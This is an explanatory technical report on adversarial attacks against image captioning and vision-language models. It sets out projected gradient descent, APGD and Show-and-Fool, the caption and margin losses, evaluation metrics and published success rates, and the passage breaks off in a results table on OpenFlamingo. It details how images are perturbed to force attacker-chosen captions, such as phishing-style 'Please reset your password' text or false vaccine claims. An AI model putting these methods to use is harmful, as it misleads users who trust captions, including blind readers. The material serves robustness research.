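# Projected gradient descent and its diverse-input variant as attacks on image captioning models

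## What is an image captioning model, and what does it mean to attack one?

An image captioning model, or captioner, takes an image and generates a sentence describing it. The term covers both the small systems that researchers built for this one job in the mid-2010s and current vision-language models, which handle many kinds of questions about an image and write a caption when asked. An attack on a captioner alters the image, usually by amounts people hardly notice, until the caption is wrong or is a sentence the attacker chose.

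Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way to find such an alteration. It changes the pixels in many small steps, each computed from the gradient (how the model's error changes as each pixel changes), and keeps the total change under a fixed limit. The diverse-input variant, DI-PGD, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing a gradient. This is meant to make the altered image also work on captioners the attacker cannot inspect. Much of the evidence on input diversity comes from image classifiers, which output a label such as "panda" rather than a sentence, so the difference between results for captions and results for class labels matters throughout this report.

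### From pixels to a sentence

A captioner has two main parts. The encoder turns the image into feature vectors, lists of numbers that summarise its content. The decoder turns those vectors into text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image and the tokens already produced. The system picks one, appends it and repeats, until it picks a special token that ends the sentence. For an image x and a caption y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole caption is therefore a product:

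p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decoder produces the caption "a red stop sign" by giving "a" a probability of 0.8 as the first token, then "red" 0.5, "stop" 0.9, "sign" 0.95 and the end token 0.5. The probability of the whole caption is the product of these, about 0.17. In practice researchers work with the caption loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Here the loss is about 1.77, and a less likely caption would have a higher loss. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute how the loss changes with each pixel in the image.

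Each token depends on the earlier ones, so a change near the start of a caption tends to carry through to the end. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph that their captioner had described as a red stop sign by a road. The captioner then produced a fluent but unrelated caption, "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed".

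The captioner in that experiment was Show and Tell, an early and much-copied design. To build it, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, joined a convolutional neural network (CNN), then the usual tool for recognising objects, to a recurrent neural network (RNN) of a kind that had worked well in machine translation. The CNN squeezes the image into a single vector, and the RNN receives that vector once, before the first word. The follow-up, Show, Attend and Tell, keeps a separate vector for each portion of the image and weights the portions anew for each word, as the survey *Image Captioning based on Deep Learning Methods* (2019) describes. Later designs replace the CNN with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them jointly, and replace the RNN with a large language model that has already learned from text. They differ mostly in the connector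 between the two:

- In BLIP-2, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) train a small bridging network that condenses the encoder's output (257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, for one of the encoders they use) into 32 vectors of 768 numbers. A further layer converts these into the language model's input format, and they go in front of the text.
- In LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, multiply each image vector by one learned matrix, which places it in the same space as the language model's word vectors.
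- In OpenFlamingo, Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) insert extra layers into the language model, through which the text being generated draws on the image features.

The same basic design is still used in much larger models. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a connector with 50 million parameters between an encoder with about 400 million and a language model with 743 billion, in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*.

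The encoder's origin matters most to an attacker. OpenFlamingo, LLaVA and one version of BLIP-2 all use the ViT-L/14 encoder from CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text, and all three left its weights unchanged. Anyone can therefore download an exact copy of that part of the captioner. Sharing encoders is common, and *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular. But according to Lee and colleagues, developers of most current vision-language models train the encoder further, together with the language model, so its weights drift from the public version.

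### Small changes to an image

The altered image is called an adversarial example, a term from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). That paper reported that an imperceptible but carefully chosen perturbation could change a classifier's label arbitrarily, and that the same altered images often fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. Both findings concerned class labels. Chen and colleagues describe their 2017 work as the first to craft adversarial examples for captioning.

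"Small" needs a definition, and the usual one is a cap on every pixel value. A digital colour image normally stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If δ is the perturbation, meaning the list of all the changes, then its l-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest single change in the list. The perturbation budget ε is the most that this norm may be. Attackers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, which is why they write budgets as fractions of 255:

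| Budget ε | Largest change to any value | Where a value of 120 may end up |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 level, or 0.4% of the range | 119 to 121 |
| 8/255 | 8 levels, or 3.1% | 112 to 128 |
| 16/255 | 16 levels, or 6.3% | 104 to 136 |

The smallest budget that works in an ordinary image file is 1/255, because the file rounds pixel values to whole numbers and erases finer changes. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attack OpenFlamingo with budgets of 1/255 and 4/255 and describe the changes as hardly visible, especially at the smaller budget. They consider 16/255 large. The budget limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change, so an attack can use the full budget on every pixel.

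That freedom largely explains why such tiny changes have any effect. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) consider a model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can raise every value whose weight is positive and lower every value whose weight is negative, each by ε. These changes all push the sum in the same direction, so it shifts by ε times the number of values times the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 1/255 the sum moves by about 590 times that average size, although no value moves by more than one level. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to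 apply, and support this with experiments on classifiers.

Chen and colleagues measure the overall (Euclidean) length of the perturbation and trade it off against the attack's success. They set no fixed limit per pixel, so their distortion figures do not convert into a budget ε.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The victim model is the model the attacker wants to fool. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the victim model. NIST's white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the training data. In work on captioners, white-box means only that the attacker has all the weights, as anyone does with an open model. A black-box attacker has none of the weights and can at most submit images and read the resulting captions. Gray-box covers the range in between. For captioners, it usually means having the encoder but not the decoder,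 which is realistic because public encoders exist. Such an attacker cannot compute the caption loss and has to use a feature loss, which depends only on the encoder's output vectors.

An attacker with no access to the victim's weights can compute gradients on a different model, the surrogate, and hope that the resulting image also works on the victim. This kind of success is called transfer, and the purpose of DI-PGD is to improve it.

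Attackers also differ in what they want. An untargeted attack only has to spoil the caption. A targeted attack has to produce a particular caption or meaning. Write L(x, y) for the caption loss of sentence y on image x. With the whole model in hand, the two goals become two optimisation problems under the same constraint:

- untargeted: choose δ to maximise L(x + δ, y), where y is a correct caption, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε
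- targeted: choose δ to minimise L(x + δ, ŷ), where ŷ is the target caption, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An image has many correct captions, but the formula for the untargeted attack uses only one. Schlarmann and Hein choose one that a person wrote for the image. The model could still produce a paraphrase of that caption, but in their examples it describes something else entirely, such as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket instead of a herd of grazing horses. In some of their targeted attacks, Chen and colleagues require only that the caption contain certain keywords, in any order. One such attack made the model caption a picture of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

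An attack on a captioning model can harm anyone who relies on the caption. Vinyals and colleagues gave helping visually impaired people as one reason to build captioning models, and a blind reader cannot check the caption against the picture. Schlarmann and Hein consider a wider group: honest users who give a model they trust a manipulated picture from a third party. Their target captions include "Please reset your password" and a false claim about vaccine side effects, and they show that a caption can also direct users to a malicious website. Being able to see the picture offers little protection, because the picture looks normal and the false caption is presented as the model's own answer. This differs from a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its rules.

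### When has a caption attack worked?

An attack on a classifier can be judged by whether the label changed, but captions have no such simple test. Chen and colleagues point out that treating every caption as its own class could produce more classes than there are training images, and many of those classes would mean the same thing. Different captioners also produce different captions for the same unaltered image. The researchers compared the output of Show and Tell with that of Show, Attend and Tell on 1,000 unaltered photographs from COCO, a standard collection with five human captions per image. The agreement was 0.352 on BLEU-4, a word-overlap score that gives 1 to identical sentences. When an attack crafted on one of these captioners is used on the other, a score near 0.35 against the target caption is therefore about as good as one could expect.

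The strictest measure is exact match. Chen and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the caption equals the target word for word, while Schlarmann and Hein accept any output that contains the target. Neither test requires human judgment, but near misses count as failures. For example, a caption that describes a bear "sitting" on the bed would fail if the target says "laying".

BLEU scores a generated caption by the share of its short word sequences (up to four words long, for BLEU-4) that also occur in the reference captions, with a penalty for captions that are too short. It doesn't account for synonyms or the image, and a single wrong word lowers the score only slightly, even when it changes the meaning. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) reports a test that compares correct captions with copies in which one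 word has been replaced by a wrong one. BLEU-4 gives the correct caption the higher score only 66.2% of the time. An attack that only changes "dog" to "cat" in a caption could therefore look like a failure when measured by BLEU.

CIDEr does better on the same test, at 85.7%. It also counts shared word sequences, but it gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection, so "frisbee" counts for more than "on a". Scores start at 0 and have no upper limit, and good captioners exceed 100. When Schlarmann and Hein shuffled 1,000 human captions among the images, the average score was about 3. A captioner that drops to that level under attack is producing text no more related to the image than a random caption.

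That reading holds only if the captions resemble the references in length and style. Sarto and colleagues scored several captioners on unaltered COCO images:

| Source of the captions | Average length | CIDEr | CLIP-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | 9.1 | 97.2 | 0.715 |
| BLIP-2 | 9.6 | 146.0 | 0.782 |
| LLaVA-1.5, asked to be brief | 14.5 | 69.6 | 0.785 |
| LLaVA-1.5, default prompt | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.813 |
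| People | 10.4 | 87.6 | 0.782 |

Even without an attack, LLaVA-1.5 with its default prompt scores below the shuffled human captions, so an untargeted attack on such a captioner can't meaningfully lower its CIDEr. Even on short captions, a drop in CIDEr can partly reflect a change in style. A high score also doesn't mean that captions are as good as human ones. In 2014, Vinyals and colleagues' system matched people on CIDEr on COCO (85.5 against 85.4), but raters grading captions from 1 to 4 on another dataset, Flickr8k, gave the system an average of 2.37 and the human captions 3.89.

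The last column of the table is CLIP-S, a CLIP-based score that needs no reference captions. CLIP converts the image and the caption into vectors, and CLIP-S measures how closely the two point in the same direction. Caption length barely affects the score. It reflects whether a caption fits the image as a whole, but it can miss a small object or a single invented one. Many captioners contain a CLIP encoder, so a perturbation that changes the caption may also distort the score. An evaluator therefore has to score the new caption against the clean image, preferably with a different CLIP model from the one under attack.

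Finally, a language model can judge the caption. CLAIR asks a language model how well a caption agrees with the human references. It can recognise a paraphrase that BLEU would penalise, but it takes no image as input, and it reaches only 81.4% on the one-word test, below CIDEr. FLEUR gives a vision-language model both the image and the caption, and reaches 96.8%. FLEUR's judge, LLaVA-1.5, is itself a captioner of the kind under attack, so it too needs the clean image. Scores also depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt, so two papers that both report "success according to a language model" may have applied quite different standards.

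## How does projected gradient descent find an image that gets the wrong caption?

PGD attacks a captioner with the same kind of gradient-based optimization used to train one. During training, the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. PGD instead adjusts the image while the weights stay fixed, and it raises or lowers the loss depending on the attacker's goal. The method grew out of a single-step attack on classifiers.

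### From one step to many

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇L, contains one number for every pixel value: how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that also computes gradients in training, produces all these numbers in one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on them. It spends the whole perturbation budget at once:

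x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function replaces each value's gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero, so values with gradients of 0.3 and 0.0003 both move by ε. This makes sense because the budget caps each value separately, so moving one value doesn't reduce how far another can move. For logistic regression, a simple classifier built on a single weighted sum, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) notes that under other limits, such as a cap on the overall length of the perturbation, an attacker can use the raw gradient instead.

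In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so the directions computed at the start can be wrong by the end of a large step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples on networks whose output is made of linear pieces. The path from an image to its FGSM version crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear there. But neighbouring pieces can still have similar slopes, so the count alone doesn't show how much more damage several smaller steps could do than a single large one.

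Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, attacked Inception v3, which predicts class labels rather than captions, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. FGSM halved its accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, 2/255, but raising the budget as far as 32/255 barely reduced it further. To improve on this, they used iterated FGSM (I-FGSM), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Each step moved each pixel value by one level, and a rule of thumb set enough steps for a value to reach the edge of its budget (10 steps for a budget of 8/255). Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, later compared the two attacks on the same classifier at 15/255. FGSM produced a wrong label for 64.6% of the images and I-FGSM for 99.9%.

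Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the iterated attack as a case of projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and started it from a random point. Each iteration computes

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) )

The formula reads from the inside out:

- ∇L(x(t), y) is the gradient at the current image, which the attack recomputes at every iteration.
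- α · sign(…) moves every pixel value up or down by the step size α.
- Π is the projection, which replaces the result with the nearest permitted image. With a cap on each value, this only means clipping: anything above the original value plus ε goes back to that limit, and likewise below.
- The projection also clips every value to the valid range, 0 to 255, since anything outside it is not an image.

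Take a pixel value of 120 with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. Suppose that the attack starts from the clean image and that the gradient for this pixel is positive for five iterations and then turns negative:

| Iteration | Sign of the gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 122 | 122 |
| 2 | + | 124 | 124 |
| 3 | + | 126 | 126 |
| 4 | + | 128 | 128 |
| 5 | + | 130 | 128 |
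| 6 | − | 126 | 126 |

Projection keeps the pixel at 128 while the gradient stays positive. A pixel that starts at 252 would stop at 255, the maximum pixel value, instead of 260.

Four steps are enough to reach the limit here, but attacks on captioners often run for hundreds. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) allows up to 500 steps of 0.5/255 against the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, although eight such steps are enough to reach its limit of 4/255. The extra steps help because the best direction for one pixel depends on all the others. As those change, the pixel's gradient can change sign, and the next steps move the pixel back, as in the last row of the table.

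The name "descent" fits a targeted attack, which lowers the target's loss and so has a minus sign in front of α. An untargeted attack raises the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. Mądry and colleagues start PGD from an image drawn uniformly at random from all those within the budget, so the pixel above might begin at 117. An attacker can then repeat the run from other starting points and keep the best result. Zhang and colleagues call their attack PGD but start from the clean image, which strictly makes it I-FGSM. Papers on captioners use the name PGD for both methods.

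### From class labels to captions

None of these steps depends on what the model outputs. To attack a captioner, one only has to replace the loss. For a classifier, L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the label. The caption loss extends this to a whole sentence, with one term per token:

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x) = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x) ]

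Suppose a captioner gives the three tokens of a target caption probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.92, which add up to a loss of 3.22. If PGD changes the image so that the probabilities become 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43. A captioner that draws each token at random according to its probability would write the whole target 4% of the time before the attack and about 65% of the time after it.

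The second token contributed half of the original loss and also has the most influence on the gradient. Before a decoder outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The derivative of −log p with respect to the token's own logit is −(1 − p), which is −0.8 for a token with probability 0.2 but only −0.1 for one with probability 0.9. A targeted attack therefore works mostly on the words that are still unlikely, and less on each word as it becomes likely.

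The same formula is less convenient for an untargeted attack, which tries to make a correct caption unlikely, because the words the captioner is most confident in have the smallest gradients. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that one very confident classifier had gradients of exactly zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD barely worked on it. Dividing the classifier's logits by a constant, which changes none of its labels, made the attack much more effective. In a caption, the gradients of all the tokens add up, so a few words predicted with high confidence do not stop the attack, but they have little effect on its direction.

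The untargeted loss also has no upper limit, and one token can account for most of an increase. Cutting a single token's probability from 0.2 to 0.0001 adds 7.6 to the loss even if the other tokens' probabilities stay the same. A high loss therefore doesn't prove that the new caption is wrong, because the captioner might only have become very unlikely to use one particular word.

Some papers, including that of Zhang and colleagues, divide the loss by the number of tokens. This doesn't change a PGD step, because dividing by a positive number leaves the sign of the gradient the same. It does change the reported losses, so the 3.22 and 0.43 above would become 1.07 and 0.14.

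### How the gradient reaches the pixels

Each term of the caption loss is the probability of a token given the ones before it. To compute these terms, the attack feeds the decoder the words of the reference sentence instead of the words the decoder has just produced. This is called teacher forcing, and *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) explains that it is also the standard way to train captioners. For the target "a dog on a sofa", the attack measures the probability of "dog" after "a", of "on" after "a dog", and so on, even while the decoder on its own would still begin with "two horses".

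Teacher forcing fixes the words in advance, so every operation between the pixels and the loss is smooth enough for backpropagation. Picking the most likely token would provide no useful gradient, because a small change in the pixels usually leaves the choice the same and occasionally flips it to a different word. Teacher forcing also saves time when the decoder is a language model. Zhang and colleagues append all but the last target token to the prompt, and a single forward pass then gives the probabilities at every position.

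The backward pass runs through the model in reverse. It starts from the loss and goes through the decoder to the encoder's feature vectors, then through the encoder to the image. If v stands for the feature vectors, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

∂L/∂x = (∂v/∂x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂v

The first factor measures how each feature changes with each pixel, and computing it requires only the encoder. The second measures how the loss changes with each feature, and computing it requires the decoder. A gray-box attacker needs a feature loss because they don't have the decoder. In Show and Tell, the gradients from all the words pass back through the RNN's earlier steps and combine at the single image vector. In OpenFlamingo, they reach the image features directly through the extra layers inserted in the language model.

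Most captioners also resize and rescale an image before the encoder receives it. An attack that ignores this step optimises an image the model never processes in that form. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrote each model's preprocessing as a differentiable function, so that the gradient reaches the original image's pixels. They also rounded the finished image to whole pixel levels before testing it, because a saved file cannot store the half-level steps that the search allows.

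### Why the caption can stay the same when the loss falls

The attack computes the loss with teacher forcing, which means the decoder predicts each target token given the target tokens before it. When the model captions an image, the decoder instead uses the tokens it has already generated. This makes no difference to a decoder that always picks the top token, provided every target token is its top choice under teacher forcing. The decoder generates the first target token, so it predicts the second in the same context that the attack used, and this continues to the end of the caption.

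If one target token is not probable enough, the decoder departs from the target caption, even though the total loss can still be low. Suppose a target has ten tokens, and the attack has raised the last nine to a probability of 0.99 but the first only to 0.3, while some other word has 0.7. The loss per token is 0.13, slightly lower than the 0.14 of the successful three-token example. But the decoder starts with the other word, and the probabilities of the remaining nine tokens were calculated as if the first token were correct. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described the same mismatch in ordinary training. A decoder trained only to continue from correct words must continue from its own words at test time, and its errors can accumulate quickly.

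In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that an attack on Qwen2.5-VL can bring the loss almost to zero while the model, writing freely, still describes the original picture. They attacked 200 COCO photographs with the target "A coconut." and a budget of 16/255. The first stage ran 500 PGD iterations on the encoder, and the second ran 500 using the teacher-forced caption. They found that 47 images had a low loss after the first stage, but the free captions for 9 of these did not contain the word "coconut".

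Arokiaraj and colleagues trace the failure to the second token, "coconut", which ranked exactly 3,488th among the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary for all 200 images, attacked or clean. They interpret this rank as a fixed property of the model that no perturbation of this size can change. That explanation is hard to accept, because a token with that rank has a probability of at most 1 in 3,488, which alone adds at least 8.2 to the caption loss and makes a loss near zero impossible. An identical rank for 200 different photographs suggests instead that the image had no influence on that measurement. The ranking therefore does not explain the mismatch between loss and caption, although the mismatch itself is real. Arokiaraj and colleagues credit an earlier study with observing it in LLaVA, where it grew with the length of the target.

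The attack may still fail in practice even when every target token ranks first. Zhang and colleagues stop their attack as soon as this happens under teacher forcing, because further optimisation made the model's language worse. They don't count this as success, since the check comes before the image's pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. They also test the image with questions that differ from the prompt used in the attack. If a captioner samples its words instead of always choosing the most likely one, the caption also depends partly on chance.

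### Is PGD the strongest attack of its kind?

PGD climbs from its starting point to a nearby peak of the loss, but a much higher peak might exist elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues investigated this on classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). For each of several test images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points until the loss levelled off. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, in both normally trained networks and networks trained to resist attacks. The runs had not all reached the same peak, because the final images were about as far apart as random points within the budget.

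They conjecture from this that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the image, will do much better than PGD. If 100,000 runs all end at about the same loss, a better first-order method probably has little to gain. They accept that an isolated maximum with a higher loss could exist, but argue that gradients would be a poor way to find it.

Runs that reach similar losses can still have different outcomes on individual images. On Mądry and colleagues' attack-resistant MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% after a single run of 40 steps and 90.4% after the best of 20 such runs. Croce and Hein later used an improved version of PGD to obtain higher losses on the group's MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. So the conjecture holds up for the general method, but less well for PGD with a fixed step size and one start.

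All of this evidence comes from classifying small images into ten classes. A caption loss combines many tokens, each with tens of thousands of alternatives, and its peaks may not be as uniform. The loss on Mądry and colleagues' classifiers levelled off after a small number of iterations, whereas Schlarmann and Hein's attacks on OpenFlamingo's captions still improved when they increased the iterations from 1,000 to 5,000.

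### Adapting the step size

Croce and Hein blame much of PGD's weakness on its fixed step size. With a large step, PGD crosses the permitted range quickly but cannot settle. For example, with α = 2/255 and a start at 120, the pixel in the table can only take even values, and may jump back and forth between 126 and 128 when 127 would be best. A small step lets PGD settle well, but it explores little of the range. Plain PGD also doesn't adjust its step size to the number of iterations left or to whether the attack is making progress.

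Their Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with large steps and reduces them when progress slows. The first step size is 2ε, which is the full width of the permitted range. Each update also includes some momentum: it combines 75% of the new PGD step with 25% of the previous move, and then projects the result back into the budget. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

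- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since then.

After each halving of the step size, APGD restarts from the best image found so far. The checkpoints come closer together towards the end of the run. With 500 iterations, the first is at iteration 110 and the last three are at 435, 465 and 495. This leaves time for exploration before refinement, and a longer run has a longer exploration phase. The attacker only has to choose the number of iterations. APGD returns the best image found, which may not be the last one.

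In Croce and Hein's tests on classifiers, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models with the usual loss. Schlarmann and Hein use APGD for both kinds of caption attack, but start with a step size of ε instead of 2ε because this made the attacks on OpenFlamingo stronger. An APGD iteration takes about as much computation as a plain PGD iteration, one forward and one backward pass.

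### A price on distortion instead of a limit

Show-and-Fool, the method of Chen and colleagues, has no perturbation budget. It adds the size of the perturbation to the quantity it minimises:

minimise over δ:  c · loss(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂²

The second term is the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and a larger c makes success more likely but allows more distortion. Chen and colleagues start with c = 1 and multiply it by ten until the attack succeeds. They then try values in between to find a successful attack with less distortion. Each attempt takes 1,000 iterations of Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks.

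PGD limits the change to each pixel value in advance and does as much damage as it can within that limit, whereas Show-and-Fool looks for a small change that achieves a chosen kind of damage. Show-and-Fool penalizes large perturbations but doesn't cap them, so images that are harder to attack receive larger ones. In its successful attacks on exact captions, the average length of the perturbation was 2.2, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. In the attacks that failed even at c = 10,000, it was 23.3. For the 299 × 299 images that Inception v3 takes, a length of 2.2 means a typical change of about half a level per value, but the largest change could be many times that. PGD's limit prevents this, which makes it easier to compare two captioners under equal conditions.

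Even with the penalty, pixel values have to stay in the valid range. Chen and colleagues ensure this by expressing each pixel as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of a free variable. Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so they need no clipping. The same method can enforce a hard limit on δ, the change to each pixel value. In an attack on the image features of Qwen3-VL, Zhang and colleagues set δ = ε · tanh(w) and adjust w freely, so no value can change by more than ε.

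For the loss itself, Chen and colleagues tried the caption loss and an alternative that works on the logits. Let zₜ(k) be the logit of token k at position t, and let Sₜ be the target token there. The logit-margin loss is

Σₜ max{ −κ, maxₖ≠Sₜ zₜ(k) − zₜ(Sₜ) }

The inner difference compares the target token with its strongest rival. The attack stops working on a target token once its lead over that rival reaches the margin κ. (The paper writes κ as ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget.) With κ = 1, a target token with a logit of 7 against a rival with 9 contributes 2 to the loss. If the target rises to 10.5 and the rival stays at 9, the difference is −1.5, the formula replaces this with −1, and the token no longer affects the gradient. The gradient then comes only from positions where the target's lead is still below κ. The caption loss focuses on these positions only partly, because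 it still falls when a winning token's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The margin loss also better matches a captioner that always picks the top token, since such a captioner produces the target caption as soon as every difference is negative.

Chen and colleagues recommend the margin loss for testing captioners in general, because gradients through probabilities can vanish. The derivative of a probability with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. This is less of a problem for a targeted attack with the caption loss, because the logarithm cancels the factor p and leaves a derivative of −(1 − p), which is largest in magnitude when the target word is unlikely. On Show and Tell, which had no defences, attacks with the two losses succeeded at almost the same rate.

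The margin loss also works for attacks that only require the caption to contain certain keywords. For each keyword, Chen and colleagues count only the loss at the position where it is closest to being the top candidate, so the word can appear anywhere in the sentence. Because there is no complete target sentence for teacher forcing, they feed the decoder its own current caption, starting with that of the clean image and updating it every five iterations. Two keywords could both have a low loss at the same position, for example if "dog" and "cat" were the top two candidates for the second word, although only one of them can appear there. To prevent this, once one keyword is the top candidate at a position, the loss excludes that position for the other keywords.

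An attacker can choose the loss independently of whether a budget or a penalty limits the change to the image. Mądry and colleagues tested classifiers using PGD with a margin loss, and an attacker can also use a margin loss against a captioning model while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value.

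## How often does PGD succeed when the attacker has the whole model?

An attacker who has the weights of an undefended captioner can spoil almost any caption, even when no pixel value changes by more than one level. A targeted attack, which makes the captioner produce a particular sentence, is harder and can take thousands of iterations. Published success rates for targeted attacks range from 0% to 100%, and much of that spread comes from how strong an attack the researchers ran.

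### Exact captions on early captioners

Chen and colleagues used their Show-and-Fool attack against the captioning model Show and Tell and obtained the exact target caption for 95.8% of 1,000 COCO photographs. Show-and-Fool penalises distortion instead of capping it, so this is not a PGD result. A run of 1,000 iterations took about 38 seconds on one graphics card.

The targets were captions that Show and Tell had generated for other photographs. Chen and colleagues chose these because a captioner trained without passive sentences, for example, cannot generate one however the attacker changes the image. The 95.8% success rate therefore applies to sentences the captioner could already generate.

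The keyword version worked for 97.1% of images with one keyword, 97.5% with two and 96.0% with three. Three keywords took slightly more distortion than a whole caption (an average perturbation length of 2.6 against 2.2), although they don't constrain the rest of the caption. One likely reason is that the decoder's context keeps changing during the keyword search.

Most of the failures were near misses. For the 4.2% of images where the attack never produced the exact caption, the captions at the highest weight on the attack loss had a BLEU-4 score of 0.417 against the target. That is higher than the score between two different captioners describing the same clean photograph (0.352). Raising the weight from 10 to 10,000 made the average perturbation about seven times as large but only raised the score from 0.415 to 0.417. When the three-keyword attack failed, every caption at the highest weight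 still contained at least one of the keywords, and 59% contained two.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning*, later ran the Show-and-Fool code with the margin loss on 1,000 images with five targets each, and it produced the exact caption only 65.9% of the time. They used one fixed weight for all images, whereas Chen and colleagues searched for a suitable weight for each image, which probably explains most of the difference. In Xu and colleagues' own attack on Show, Attend and Tell, making the penalty on distortion 100 times larger reduced exact matches from 99.3% to 41.3% and the average perturbation from 4.3 to 0.75, so a penalty method's success rate is hard to interpret unless the distortion is reported with it.

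### Fixing only some of the words

Xu and colleagues also used partial captions as targets, fixing the words at certain positions and leaving the others free. For a photograph of a double-decker bus, the target was "A bird is … over a … of water", and the model produced "A bird is sitting over a truck of water".

The attack maximises the combined probability of all sentences that have the required words in the required places. Adding up the probabilities of all these sentences would take far too long, so the attack considers only the three most likely words for each unspecified position. It alternates between estimating the unspecified words and adjusting the image. The table shows how often all the required words appeared in the right places. SCST is a captioner similar to Show, Attend and Tell and was trained with reinforcement learning.

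| Words left free | Show, Attend and Tell | SCST | Show and Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 44.0% |
| 1 | 91.5% | 91.7% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 74.4% | 40.9% |
| 3 | 56.0% | 51.8% | 34.1% |

For Show, Attend and Tell and SCST, each gap in the target caption makes it harder to produce. Every fixed word depends on the words before it, and the attacker doesn't know in advance what the captioner will put in the gaps. If it puts two words where the target has room for one, every later word is in the wrong position. Show-and-Fool's keywords avoid this problem because they can appear anywhere in the caption.

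Xu and colleagues attribute the low figures for Show and Tell to its design, in which the RNN receives the image vector only once, so the image has less direct influence on later words. Consistent with this, the success rate fell from the start of the sentence to the end. But the same method reached 71.3% on another trained copy of Show and Tell, with somewhat different settings, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

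Xu and colleagues also tried a few target captions in an unusual style. Only Show, Attend and Tell produced the passive sentence "A bike is ridden by a man with a dog", and none of the three captioners produced a relative clause such as "which is orange". The test is very small, but it is consistent with Chen and colleagues' view that a captioner cannot be made to produce kinds of sentence it has not learned. A decoder built on a large language model has learned far more kinds, so an attacker has many more sentences to choose from.

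### One pixel level against OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo, which has 9 billion parameters, with 500 iterations of APGD on 1,000 images from each of two captioning datasets. These are the CIDEr scores after the untargeted attack, with no example images in the prompt:

| Captions | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.01 | 59.57 |
| Attacked, ε = 1/255 | 9.59 | 7.45 |
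| Attacked, ε = 4/255 | 1.69 | 1.17 |

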